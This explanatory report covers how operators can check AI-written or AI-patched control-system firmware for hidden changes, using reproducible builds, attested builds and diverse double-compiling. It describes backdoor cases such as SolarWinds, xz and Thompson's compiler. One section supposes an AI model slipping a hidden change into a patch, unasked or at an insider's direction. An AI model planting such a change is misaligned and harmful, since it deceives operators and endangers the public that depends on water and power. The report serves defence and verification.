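# Verifying AI-written code in critical infrastructure against hidden changes

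## Control-system firmware, AI authors and the path from source code to running device

Waterworks, power grids, gas pipelines and factories depend on small industrial computers that read measurements and switch equipment on and off. Engineers call these systems operational technology, as distinct from the information technology used in offices. Until recently, people wrote all the software on these computers. AI systems now write some of it, and they also find and repair flaws in the open-source programs that infrastructure depends on. An operator who installs such code needs good reason to believe that it does what it should and contains nothing else. A hidden change is behaviour that an author deliberately adds to software without the operator asking for it, intending it to go unnoticed. Engineers have proposed checking for hidden changes by rebuilding software independently, making devices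 report what they run, reading the source code and proving mathematically what a program can do. Each check covers only part of the path from the request for code to the equipment it controls.

### One cycle of a controller

Most of these systems are built around a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls actuators such as pumps, valves and breakers. *SoK* (López-Morales, Planta and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 133 papers on PLC security, traces the PLC back to the Modicon 084 of 1968. Before PLCs, panels of electrical relays did the same job, and engineers had to rewire them to change what they did.

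Suppose a pump fills a water tank. A sensor measures the level, and a PLC must switch the pump off when the water reaches a mark, H. The PLC does this in a loop called the scan cycle, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program once on those readings, sets its outputs, and starts again. Each pass takes milliseconds. If a pass takes too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, a test of AI-written PLC programs on simulated plants, write the loop down as equations. In slightly simplified notation:

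$$(C_{t+1}, Y_t) = \mathrm{Exec}(C_t, X_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = F(P_t, Y_t), \qquad X_{t+1} = S(P_{t+1})$$

Here $X_t$ is what the PLC reads on scan $t$, $Y_t$ is what it commands, $C_t$ is what the program stores from earlier scans, and $P_t$ is the state of the plant. $F$ is the physics and $S$ the sensors. For the tank, $P$ is the water, $X$ the level reading and $Y$ the pump command. The rule is that $Y_t$ must be "off" whenever $X_t \ge H$. Because of $C_t$, the output depends on earlier scans as well as the present reading, so seeing the pump stop once does not prove that it always will.

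Two layers of software do this work. The control logic is the plant-specific program, which for the tank is a few lines that compare the level with H and set the pump output. An engineer writes it on an ordinary computer, called the engineering station, usually in one of the languages of the IEC 61131-3 standard, and loads it into the PLC. The vendor supplies the firmware, which starts the device, reads the inputs, drives the outputs and handles the network. Every customer with that model runs the same firmware. López-Morales and colleagues also distinguish an operating system and a runtime environment, but for the question of hidden changes, all the vendor's software on the device can count as firmware. The control logic receives the water level and sends commands to the pump only through the firmware, so the pump may fail to stop even if the control logic is flawless.

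Owners have good reasons to leave a working PLC alone. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, puts the life of such equipment at 10 to 15 years "and sometimes longer", compared with three to five for office computers. Vendors often develop it for one specific use. Both vendor and owner have to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, and because many of the processes run continuously, the owner has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. The system may then need revalidation. Older devices may also lack the computing power for encryption or error logs, with no way to add it. A patch installed in 2026 may still be running in 2040, and a check that needs new hardware in the device will take about as long to reach the whole installed base.

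### From request to pump

Suppose the vendor of the tank's PLC learns of a flaw in how its firmware handles network messages and has an AI system write the patch. The patch should fix the flaw and leave everything else unchanged, including the stop at H. Following the patch through five stages shows where a hidden change could enter.

A firmware change starts as a request in ordinary language, such as to fix one flaw and change nothing else. The request leaves out much of what the operator wants, because everyone in the trade takes it for granted. The AI system responds with source code, text in a programming language that an engineer can read. A toolchain, meaning the compiler and its supporting programs, turns the source code into an executable, a long string of machine instructions that the processor can run but hardly anyone reads. Control logic goes through a similar step. Siemens' engineering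 software, for example, compiles it into a proprietary code called MC7. The executable then travels to the installed device, on a memory card or over a network, and replaces what was there. The last stage is the physical effect, such as whether the pump stops when the water rises and the reading reaches H.

The town that drinks the water cares about the physical effect, but the engineers can comfortably read only the source code. They have to trust everything in between or check it with tools, and almost every such check uses the same two tools.

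A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different result. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash, so comparing hashes can replace comparing the files bit by bit. Matching hashes show only that the files are identical. If the firmware on the operator's memory card has the same hash as the firmware on the vendor's website, both may still contain the same flaw or hidden change.

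To create a digital signature, the vendor uses a secret key to compute it from the hash of the executable. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these bits. A valid signature shows the operator of the tank that the patch came from the vendor, or from someone who got hold of the vendor's key, and that nobody altered it on the way. It is not evidence of which source code the executable came from or what the executable will do at level H. If the vendor's toolchain had corrupted the patch, the vendor would unknowingly sign the corrupted version, and the signature would still be valid.

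### What AI systems write today

AI-written control logic is already a commercial product. In November 2025, *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025) still described significant gaps between research results and what industry needs. Five months later, Siemens (2026) began selling an agent that plans, writes and tests PLC code inside its engineering software, after pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. The agent is available to more than 600,000 potential users. None of the three pilot customers Siemens names is a utility. On December 3, 2026, Rockwell Automation and NVIDIA showed a similar agent that runs on local hardware, with a product due in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026).

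The most detailed account of actual use comes from the robot maker KUKA. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes control logic, compiles it, runs it with test inputs and repairs what fails. KUKA's engineers used agents on several internal projects and, according to the projects' own reports, saved an average of 45% of development time. The code must still pass plant-specific tests and engineer-led commissioning before it goes into operation.

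The public evidence on AI-written embedded software, the broader class that includes firmware, comes from laboratory tests rather than working infrastructure such as pumping stations. *EmbedGym* (2026) has coding agents develop and debug firmware without physical hardware. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) simulates both the chip and the plant around it so that the benchmark is safe and repeatable.

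The best figures on AI-written patches come from the open-source software that much of the world's infrastructure relies on. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities on their own. Seven teams reached the final, for which the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs (DARPA first gave the number as 70, then corrected it). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152.

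The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java, and produced 11 patches for such flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for Java programs. Because firmware is mostly written in C, this is less encouraging than the results on planted flaws, where the systems did about equally well in both languages, though 11 patches are a small sample. Patches ranged from one line to more than 300. The published totals count flaws found and fixed, but do not measure whether any patch also did something that nobody had asked for.

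AI-written code is now common elsewhere in software. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, ran a detector over the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that between 2022 and 2025 AI-written code was concentrated in tests, boilerplate and the code connecting components, while people still wrote most core logic and security-critical settings. That division of work has probably shifted since. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reports on a study that found verification has not kept up.

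None of this evidence covers firmware in live plants. The vendors' announcements concern control logic, the embedded benchmarks run in simulation, and DARPA's contest used open-source programs. There seems to be no public figure for how much of the firmware now running in pumps and breakers is AI-written or AI-patched. Official guidance does not fill the gap. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) places language models mainly in business networks, but a model there can still write code that runs on a controller. The example of the tank and its patch is plausible, but nobody has documented a real case in any detail.

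### Honest mistakes and hidden changes

An honest mistake can flood the tank just as a hidden change can, and mistakes are common. Kim and colleagues had six models write control programs for 100 simulated tasks. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, succeeded in 84% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, where separate jobs compete for the same equipment. Among GPT-5.5's cases whose programs had passed a basic check of their form, inputs and outputs, 37% still ended in a failed task or a safety violation. In a typical error, the program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, even within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

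Nobody intended that, which affects how much a test can show. Accidental mistakes aren't designed to avoid tests, so enough varied tests will reveal them at some rate, and an engineer can use that rate to judge roughly how far to trust the next program. An author who wants a change to go unnoticed knows that tests are coming and may know which ones, so a good benchmark score is no evidence about the change.

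Such an author could be an outsider who corrupts a tool or model that the vendor uses, without touching the patch itself. Outsiders certainly want to get into these controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in August 2026 of an active campaign against Siemens PLCs. Those attackers targeted devices exposed to the internet rather than a toolchain, but the motive for corrupting a toolchain would be the same. A contributor using the name "Jia Tan" also tried to plant a hidden backdoor in XZ Utils, a small tool that comes with several versions of Linux. Until then, open-source projects had assumed that all contributors mean well, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025).

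An insider who already has legitimate access at the vendor or the plant directs the model to add a hidden change, and the model complies. The request on file then differs from the one the model received, so comparing the patch with the request on file is a sensible place to begin.

A model might also make a hidden change that nobody asked for, pursuing aims it acquired in training. NIST's 2023 list of threats includes hostile governments, disgruntled employees, human error and natural disasters, but not this. Neither Siemens nor Tu and colleagues report a case. It is still worth planning for, because AI agents now cover so much of the path from source code to running device. The agent at KUKA can compile a program, load it and control its execution, and Siemens advertises in *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* that its agent validates its own work. A dishonest human programmer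 would normally have to get past the colleagues who do the building and testing. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) respond to this breadth of access with a ladder of permissions from chat up to deployment, on which an engineer controls every step that has real-world effects. This limits what the agent can do unasked, but it doesn't ensure that the engineer can tell what he is approving.

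### Correspondence and acceptability

Two questions about the tank's patch are easy to confuse, and each check in this field addresses all or part of only one.

Correspondence is the property that an executable, or whatever a device is running, is exactly what the stated source code should produce. Someone who knows nothing about water can check it by comparing bits. Acceptability is the property that the source code specifies the behavior the operator wants. Checking this requires someone who knows that the pump must stop at H and has thought about what should happen when the sensor fails.

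The source can be clean without the executable matching it, and vice versa. If the patch's source is clean but a corrupted compiler adds something to the executable, reviewers will be right to approve the source, but the tank's controller will run different code. If the AI system wrote the hidden change into the source itself, an uncorrupted toolchain will translate it faithfully, the vendor will sign it, and the hashes will match at every step. An operator who checks only that the bits match will then confirm that the controller is running the program built from that source, but won't detect the hidden change.

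The agent at KUKA performs a small part of a correspondence check. Before delivering a program, it compares the hash of the source file with the hash of the file that last compiled successfully, and any edit cancels all earlier test results. This prevents the file from changing between checking and delivery. The check does not cover the executable or the device, and the tests with live inputs run on a separate copy that contains extra test code. Tu and colleagues designed the rule to prevent mix-ups in honest work, and it is a good rule for that purpose.

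Checking acceptability is difficult because somebody has to write down what the operator wants. In one of the cases that Kim and colleagues examined, an AI workflow wrote both a control program and the properties for checking it. The program passed the check but got stuck on the simulated plant, because the program and the properties shared the same misreading of a sensor. The program waited for confirmation that a workpiece had arrived before releasing it, as the properties required, but the workpiece could not arrive until it was released. The mistake was unintentional. The equivalent arrangement in the tank example would be to let the author of the patch also decide what counts as stopping at H.

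## Reproducible builds

The obvious way to test correspondence for the tank's patch is for someone other than the vendor to run the source code through the same toolchain and check whether it produces the same executable. Each run of the toolchain from source code to executable is called a build. For a long time, a mismatch meant very little, because two honest builds of the same program often differed in small ways, such as the time of day that the compiler had written into the file.

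In the 1990s the company Cygnus got several compilers and related tools to build identically every time, but outsiders learned of this only 25 years later, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025). Interest grew when Bitcoin's developers arranged identical builds in 2011 so that nobody could slip users an altered program that stole their coins. The Tor Browser's developers did the same in 2013 because they feared attacks aimed at its users. Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, took up the idea that same year, although many people had thought it impossible for Debian.

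### Definition and procedure

*Definitions*, published by the Reproducible Builds project, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified outputs. The environment includes the versions of the compiler and every other component the build uses, plus any settings that affect the result. The outputs are what the user installs, such as an executable or a complete firmware image, but not the logs. *They don't care about this* (2026) describes a looser standard under which two executables need only behave identically, though this is far harder to establish than a matching hash.

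The software's publisher decides which inputs to list, and the test does not examine them. If the tank's vendor lists a ready-made file from a chip supplier, the firmware can reproduce perfectly even though no outsider has seen the file's source code.

When Debian's servers build a package, a program bundled for installation, they also save a record of the build environment. A rebuilder, an independent party that repeats builds, fetches the source code and this record, installs the same tool versions, and runs the build again. It then compares the hash of its result with that of the package Debian distributes. Levsen, who works on the system, describes it in *reproduce.debian.net* (2026). If the hashes differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both files, turns them into readable text and lists the differences, and somebody then has to find the cause.

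Running a rebuilder doesn't take much equipment. Drexel and colleagues ran one for Arch Linux on a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory, though the largest packages need at least twice that. It checked for new packages every five minutes. The team found a previously unnoticed packaging fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites. They also found out why fwupd, which updates device firmware on Linux computers, did not build reproducibly, and sent its developers a fix.

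A match shows that the listed source and tools produce the published executable on both the publisher's machine and the rebuilder's. To go undetected, an intruder who altered the publisher's build would have to alter the rebuilder's in exactly the same way. But this works only if the rebuilder compares its result with the file users receive. Debian's older test service instead builds each package twice under deliberately varied conditions and compares the two results. This is a good way to find sources of difference, but it can't expose a compromised build server, because the server's output is not part of the comparison. Debian now runs both kinds of test, and in its May report, Reproducible Builds (2026) calls the distinction between them essential.

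### Why honest builds differ

Drexel and colleagues tallied 422 documented causes of differences between builds, of which 30% were timestamps, 17% randomness and 16% file paths. Each has a standard remedy. For timestamps, developers agreed on a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives build tools a fixed date to use instead of the clock. For paths, the build replaces the name of the folder it ran in with a neutral one. Randomness often comes from file order. A disk may return the same files in a different sequence each time, and the build packs them in that sequence unless it sorts them first. Espressif's *Reproducible Builds*, written for programmers of the company's microcontrollers, describes all three remedies, with an option that omits the build date.

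Some inputs are harder to notice. Reproducible Builds describes a case in which Arch Linux's rebuilder listed the text-search program grep as reproducible, but another person's rebuilder did not. The build was fetching translations from a remote server, and these had changed in the meantime. Arch rebuilders do not retest a package once it has passed, so a package may stay listed as reproducible after it has stopped being so.

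Builds can stop being reproducible over time, which is a problem for equipment as long-lived as a PLC. The best evidence on ageing comes from F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps. In its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises work by Nanni, Malka and colleagues, who tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible, the oldest from 2018. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those were still reproducible, or about 78% of the total. Most builds that failed did so because a component was no longer available. A utility that wants to rebuild its firmware in 2040 has to make sure that someone stores the toolchain and every component now.

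Many firmware images contain a digital signature that a rebuilder can't reproduce without the vendor's secret key, so a plain comparison of hashes would fail. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* describes a tool for comparing such images. This approach is reasonable, but someone then has to check that the tool ignores differences only in the signature.

The same problem comes up with any standard looser than identical bits. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) grades matches in levels. The strictest level requires identical bytes. The next allows identical files to be packed differently, and the one after that allows differences only in parts that do not run, such as documentation. The paper leaves out a possible further level, for code that differs but behaves the same, because the analysis needed to show this may be incomplete or unsound. Excluding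 that level would also be sensible for a pump controller.

### Signatures and build records

A valid signature on the tank's patch shows who published it, while a matching rebuild shows which source code it came from, even if an attacker controlled the vendor's build server. Build provenance falls between the two. It records which source revision and tools were used to make a file, and where and when it was made. The industry specification SLSA includes a format for such records, and in-toto provides a standard form of statement to carry them.

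Provenance records are useful even when nobody rebuilds the software. If a build tool is found to be compromised, the records show which products it was used to build, as Cannon points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026). The weakness of provenance is that the build system usually writes the record itself. Arko and Asad (2026) object in *Kettle* that an ordinary record proves only that some system made a statement. An intruder who controls the build server can add code during compilation and still issue a record that names the clean source.

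Their own system, Kettle, produces attested builds, in which the processor signs evidence of how the software was built. The build runs inside a virtual machine that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer and from its administrators. Kettle hashes the source code, the components and the toolchain, runs the build, hashes the result and puts all these hashes into a provenance document. The hash of that document goes into a report that the processor signs with a key traceable to AMD or Intel. To check a file, a customer verifies the processor's signature, confirms that the isolated machine was running a known version of Kettle, and compares the hashes. The customer does not have to repeat the build, and the build does not have to be reproducible.

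In exchange, the customer has to trust the processor's maker and its firmware, and accept that someone with physical access to the machine and special equipment could defeat the protection. The customer also needs to know what value the processor should produce for a genuine copy of Kettle. Arko and Asad make Kettle's system image reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it and calculate that value. Attested builds therefore still depend on reproducible ones, but only for one Kettle image per release rather than for every product.

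An attested build may be the more attractive option for a PLC vendor that will not publish its source code. If an outside laboratory had reviewed the source under an agreement, the attested build could show the waterworks that its firmware came from the revision the laboratory reviewed. Without an independent review, the waterworks learns only that its firmware came from source code with a certain hash.

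### How much software reproduces

Debian has gone furthest in making reproducibility a rule. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that the system "must ship reproducible packages". Since May 9, the software that admits packages to the pool for the next release, Debian 14, has held back new packages that fail to reproduce and existing ones that used to reproduce but no longer do. However, Gevers invited requests for exceptions in a follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), and older packages that never reproduced may stay for now, according to Levsen's slides.

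On the day the rule took effect, Levsen reported that 98.3% of the architecture-independent packages planned for Debian 14 reproduced, with 419 failing. Two days later, 23,731 passed (98.29%) and 414 failed, according to Rudra in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (2026). News reports repeat this figure, but these packages are mostly scripts, data and documentation that run or display on any processor. Packages compiled for a particular processor matter more to an operator of controllers. For these, Levsen gives 97.2% for ordinary PCs and servers, 97.1% for the 32-bit ARM chips common in small devices, and 91.6% for the newer RISC-V design.

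In June, kpcyrd (2026) reported in *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* that every package in the basic container image of Debian's development version is now reproducible. Levsen's May figures for Debian 13, the version people were running, were lower, at 95.6% for PCs and servers and 82.7% for security updates. The security figure is based on few packages, only 15 of which failed, but operators install these updates in a hurry.

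The few percent of packages that still fail to reproduce matter more than their number suggests, because a backdoored package could go unnoticed among them. Nearly all the failures have mundane causes, and as long as there are hundreds of them, nobody will look very hard at one more. Levsen's list of common causes starts with timestamps, repeated several times, and ends with the remark that there might be backdoors somewhere in there.

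Reproducibility is worse outside the Linux distributions, because authors build packages on their own machines and upload the result. Solarin and colleagues studied 34,005 packages from four large collections, including npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Depending on the collection, 53% to 87% of completed rebuilds matched at one of their three levels. The most common obstacle was identifying which source revision the author had used. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages came with a signed provenance record. Results under the strict definition are much lower. In a study of 12,180 popular PyPI releases by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical bytes in 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds.

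### Firmware and embedded systems

Vendors of industrial devices often assemble their own version of Linux with the Yocto Project's tools. The project's *Reproducible Builds* describes its goal as identical output whatever the date, folder or host computer, and Purdie reports in *Reproducible OS images* (2025) that all packages in the core layer achieve this. The core layer is enough for a basic Linux system, but the guarantee no longer holds once a vendor adds another layer. A vendor of pump controllers has to add one because the core doesn't include the code for controlling pumps. Yocto advises vendors to make their builds reproducible before they finalise the product, because by the first update it is too late.

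Yocto also points out that if builds are reproducible and a programmer fixes one component, only that component should change in the finished system. Building the tank's firmware before and after the patch and comparing the two would test whether the AI system changed anything besides the network code. A change in the component that drives the pump output would need an explanation. The comparison is harder to interpret on small controllers that store all their firmware as one file, because a few extra instructions in one place can shift addresses everywhere else. It also can't rule out hidden changes in the network component, which was supposed to change.

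OpenWrt, which makes free firmware for routers, shows that whole firmware images can be built reproducibly. The announcement of Gingerich's October 2026 talk, *OpenWrt is reproducible! How we got there and what we learned*, describes OpenWrt as having been fully reproducible for "a few months". That slightly overstates the time, because as late as July 21, Spooren (2026) reported in *Disabling fake signing of firmware images* that the images for one family of ARM devices had only just become reproducible, after a meaningless signature was removed from the build. Reproducible Builds' July report also mentions a new public page with the results of rebuilding OpenWrt's firmware.

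Instead of Linux, many microcontrollers run a real-time operating system, which guarantees a response within a set time. Zephyr is a widely used open-source example. A developer complained in *Verify builds are reproducible in the CI* (keith-zephyr, 2022) that nothing in the project tested for reproducibility, and that it had been broken for an unknown time before anyone repaired it. Other contributors replied that Zephyr builds reproduce most of the time. By April 2023 a related audio project was automatically comparing builds made on Linux and on Windows for every proposed change. These accounts are several years old, but they show that developers may not know whether a project's builds are still reproducible.

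Levsen's list of participating projects includes the Civil Infrastructure Platform, which maintains Linux for industrial use. No PLC maker appears on that list or on his partial list of organisations at the yearly Reproducible Builds meetings.

### SolarWinds and xz

Whether a comparison reveals a hidden change depends on what is compared. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, which sells network management software, and were adding malicious code during the build. The programmers' source code stayed clean, so checking it would not have revealed the addition. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the altered software and sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

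Comparing the shipped SolarWinds product with an independent build from the company's source code would have shown the change. Reviewing the source code or checking the signature, which was genuine, would not have helped. A provenance record written by the same build system would have named the right revision, and building the product twice on the compromised system might well have given the same altered result both times. Cannon cites SolarWinds as evidence that the benefit of independent rebuilds is real. But because the product was closed, only SolarWinds, or someone it had given the source code to, could have made the comparison.

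In the XZ Utils attack, discovered in 2024, the build process worked correctly on source files that had been tampered with. A contributor known as "Jia Tan" had won enough trust to publish releases. The source archive for a new release contained a build instruction that was missing from the project's public repository, where other programmers could see and discuss every change. That instruction activated harmful code, which was also in the repository, disguised as test data.

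A rebuilder who started from the release archive, as Linux distributions commonly did, would have reproduced the backdoored program bit for bit and reported a match. Comparing the files in the release archive with those in the repository would have revealed a difference. Building the program from the repository and comparing the result with the distributed package would also have revealed one.

Release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference between the two is not necessarily a sign of an attack. To sort the harmless differences from the rest, auditors first have to find the right revision to compare with. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried this on 2,984 popular Python packages in further work that Reproducible Builds summarised in July. The usual method of matching version labels seemed to work for 85% of the packages, but auditors would have had to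 search more than 10.3 million revisions for the remaining 15%. Matching by file contents cut this to under 65,000. These numbers do not carry over directly to XZ Utils, which is a C program with a different release process.

Together, the two cases suggest rebuilding the tank's patch from the repository where the engineers reviewed the change, and comparing the result with the file on the operator's memory card. If the rebuild starts from a release archive instead, or the comparison uses a file still on the vendor's server, the check could miss an alteration made between the repository and the archive or between the server and the card.

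### Source code, closed firmware and shared tools

A hidden change in the patch's source code would still go unnoticed, since every rebuilder would reproduce it and report a match. Levsen makes this point about insecure software in general, and Arko and Asad make it about attested builds, which include any backdoor in the source and accurately record the revision that introduced it. Reproducible builds leave a hostile author fewer places to hide something, and those that remain are mainly the source code and the listed inputs. They also take the build out of the author's control, which helps when one AI agent writes, compiles and tests a program. Rebuilding takes no judgement, so an ordinary script can do it without any AI system.

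Most owners of PLCs can't use the method, because the vendor keeps the firmware's source code secret. They can ask the vendor to have an independent party rebuild the firmware, as Britain tried to do with Huawei's telecoms equipment, but the owner would still have to trust that party's result.

Anyone may rebuild open software, by contrast, but hardly anyone does. Levsen counts five or six rebuilders for Debian and asks the audience whether they really want to put all their trust in him. Some rebuilders may also not be independent of each other. kpcyrd, who develops the rebuilding software, chose not to display how many parties had confirmed a package, because three web addresses may belong to two operators. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that users gain nothing from rebuilds until the programs that install software warn about mismatched files or refuse to install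 them. kpcyrd mentions one tool that can enforce such a rule on Debian.

Adding more rebuilders does not help if they all use the same corrupted tool. By definition, they must use the same toolchain as the publisher, so a compiler that inserts a hidden change will insert it on every machine. Drexel and colleagues note that the executable can then contain malicious code and still be completely reproducible.

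## Diverse double-compiling

An engineer who distrusts the compiler that builds the tank's firmware could read its source code and recompile it, but this requires a compiler, usually an older version of the same one. For example, developers build each new version of GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, with an earlier version. If the older compiler contains a hidden change, it can insert that change into the new compiler even when the new compiler's source code is clean. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests for this using a second, unrelated compiler.

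### The trusting-trust attack

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the problem in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. They pointed out that an intruder could hide a trap door in the Multics compiler for the PL/I language. Because that compiler was itself written in PL/I, the trap door could survive every recompilation.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the trusting-trust attack famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. In this attack, a corrupted build tool alters what it builds, including later copies of itself, while all the source code stays clean. Thompson had altered a C compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The compiler also added the alteration to every new copy of itself it compiled, so Thompson could restore the original source code and leave nothing there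 for a reviewer to find.

Thompson tried his compiler out on another group at Bell Labs. David A. Wheeler wrote in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which worked out DDC in detail, that the group never detected the attack. He has since corrected the story on a web page with the same title. Thompson recalled in 2021 that a bug had made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. They noticed the growth and played with the compiler until the self-copying broke, possibly without ever realising what they had found. A more careful attacker would avoid such a bug.

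Attacks on compilers have since happened outside the laboratory. The Induc virus, found in 2009, infected compilers for the language Delphi, which then infected every program they compiled. In 2015 a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps. Skrimstad later demonstrated a self-copying attack on the compiler for Go, a modern language widely used in industry.

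For two decades most specialists thought that nothing could be done, and Schneier (2006) wrote in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that "everyone knows that there's no defense". The programmer Henry Spencer had suggested a check with a second compiler in a short 1998 post, but he did not pursue the idea and eventually forgot it. Wheeler took it up, named it, and published a paper in 2005 that covered compilers built from their own source code. His dissertation extended the method to all compilers and added formal proofs.

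### Two compilations and a comparison

Write $c(s, b)$ for the executable that results from compiling source code $s$ with compiler $b$. The compiler under test is an executable, $c_A$, and its supplier provides the source code $s_A$ that supposedly belongs to it. The supplier also states which compiler produced $c_A$. That compiler is the parent, with executable $c_P$ and source code $s_P$. If the supplier's account is true, then

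$$c_A = c(s_A, c_P).$$

The tester brings along a separate compiler, the trusted compiler $c_T$, and retraces this history without running either $c_P$ or $c_A$:

$$\text{stage1} = c(s_P, c_T), \qquad \text{stage2} = c(s_A, \text{stage1}).$$

The tester then compares stage2 with $c_A$ bit by bit. If they are identical, $c_A$ corresponds to $s_A$, provided that certain assumptions hold.

DDC requires stage1 and $c_P$ to behave the same way when run, but it never requires $c_T$ to produce the same bits as another compiler. Stage1 and $c_P$ are compiled from the same source code by different compilers, so they normally consist of different machine instructions. Because two compilers rarely turn the same source code into the same executable, many people conclude that the comparison must fail. Wheeler lists this among the misconceptions that are especially hard to dispel.

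Wheeler gives the example of a C program that calculates 2 + 2 and prints the result. Two working compilers will turn it into two different executables, but both executables will print 4. When the program is itself a compiler, its output is an executable, so $c_P$ and stage1 should produce the same executable, bit for bit, when given $s_A$. The output of $c_P$ is $c_A$, and the output of stage1 is stage2. Diverse double-compiling uses two compilations because the second removes the differences that the first introduced. The trusted compiler may even produce code for another type of processor.

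The simplest case is $s_P = s_A$. Suppliers often compile a new compiler with itself before release so that it benefits from its own latest optimisations. Suppose a tester checks such a copy of GCC using Intel's compiler. Compiling GCC's source code with Intel's compiler gives stage1, which behaves as GCC but consists of instructions that Intel's compiler generated. Compiling the same source code with stage1 then gives GCC as GCC itself would have compiled it, which is what $c_A$ ought to be.

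Now suppose that $c_A$ is corrupted. If the tester simply recompiles $s_A$ with $c_A$, this produces $c_A$ again, because the corrupted compiler recognises its own source code and reinserts the corruption. An uncorrupted compiler also reproduces itself, so this check can't distinguish the two. In DDC, however, the tester never runs $c_A$ and only compares it with stage2. Stage2 is built from clean source code with an uncorrupted chain of tools, so it lacks the corruption and the comparison fails.

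Recompiling in the ordinary way is still a sensible first step, which Wheeler compares to the control in an experiment. If the supplier's own procedure doesn't reproduce $c_A$, something about the build is unknown or uncontrolled, and DDC will not reproduce $c_A$ either.

The compiler for the tank's controller was probably built by a different compiler, its parent. Vendors normally compile firmware on a PC, with a compiler that runs on the PC and produces code for the controller's chip. Such a compiler can't produce a copy of itself that runs on the PC, so an ordinary PC compiler must have built it. Testing it requires the source code of both compilers. Someone also has to review both sources, because a hidden change in $s_P$ would appear in both stage1 and $c_P$, and could then reach stage2 and $c_A$ in the same form. In that case, the comparison would succeed even though $s_A$ was clean.

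### What the proofs establish

Wheeler stated the method in first-order logic and had one program find the proofs and another check every step. A third program confirmed that the assumptions of each proof are consistent. Formalizing the proofs was useful because the earlier hand proofs had not allowed for compilers that run on different kinds of computer.

The main theorem is that if stage2 equals $c_A$, then $c_A$ does exactly what $s_A$ specifies, with nothing added, missing or changed. The argument is short:

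1. Assume that $c_T$ translates $s_P$ accurately. Then stage1 does exactly what $s_P$ specifies.
2. Assume that $s_P$ specifies a compiler that translates $s_A$ accurately. Then stage1 translates $s_A$ accurately, and stage2 does exactly what $s_A$ specifies.
3. If $c_A$ and stage2 are the same bits, the same is true of $c_A$.

The argument does not depend on where $c_A$ came from. A match would show the same thing even if a hostile supplier had made $c_A$, or if an AI agent had written and compiled it with nobody watching.

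The test would be of little use if honest compilers regularly failed it, so Wheeler also proved that an honest compiler always passes. This proof takes more assumptions. The supplier must have made $c_A$ by compiling $s_A$ with $c_P$, and $c_P$ must correspond to $s_P$. The compiler that $s_P$ describes must be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output every time for the same input, and it must not depend on anything that the programming language leaves open. In C, for example, the basic integer type is only guaranteed to hold 16-bit values. A program that adds one to such an integer will turn 5 into 6 everywhere, but given 2,147,483,648 it may do different things depending on the compiler. The compiler that $s_P$ describes only has to meet these conditions when its input is $s_A$. The trusted compiler need not be deterministic.

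A final short proof shows that $c_P$ corresponds to $s_P$, as assumed, if an earlier compiler, the grandparent of $c_A$, translated $s_P$ accurately.

A mismatch is much harder to interpret than a match, because it shows that at least one of the assumptions behind the honest case is false but doesn't show which. Someone may have tampered with $c_A$, but the supplier may also have compiled it with another good compiler, or the file may have a few unused bytes at the end.

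### The trusted compiler

The test depends mostly on $c_T$ being trusted, which here means only that the tester has good reason to believe $c_T$ contains nothing that would affect this particular test. It can be slow and full of bugs, and can even insert malicious code into other programs, as long as it translates $s_P$ accurately.

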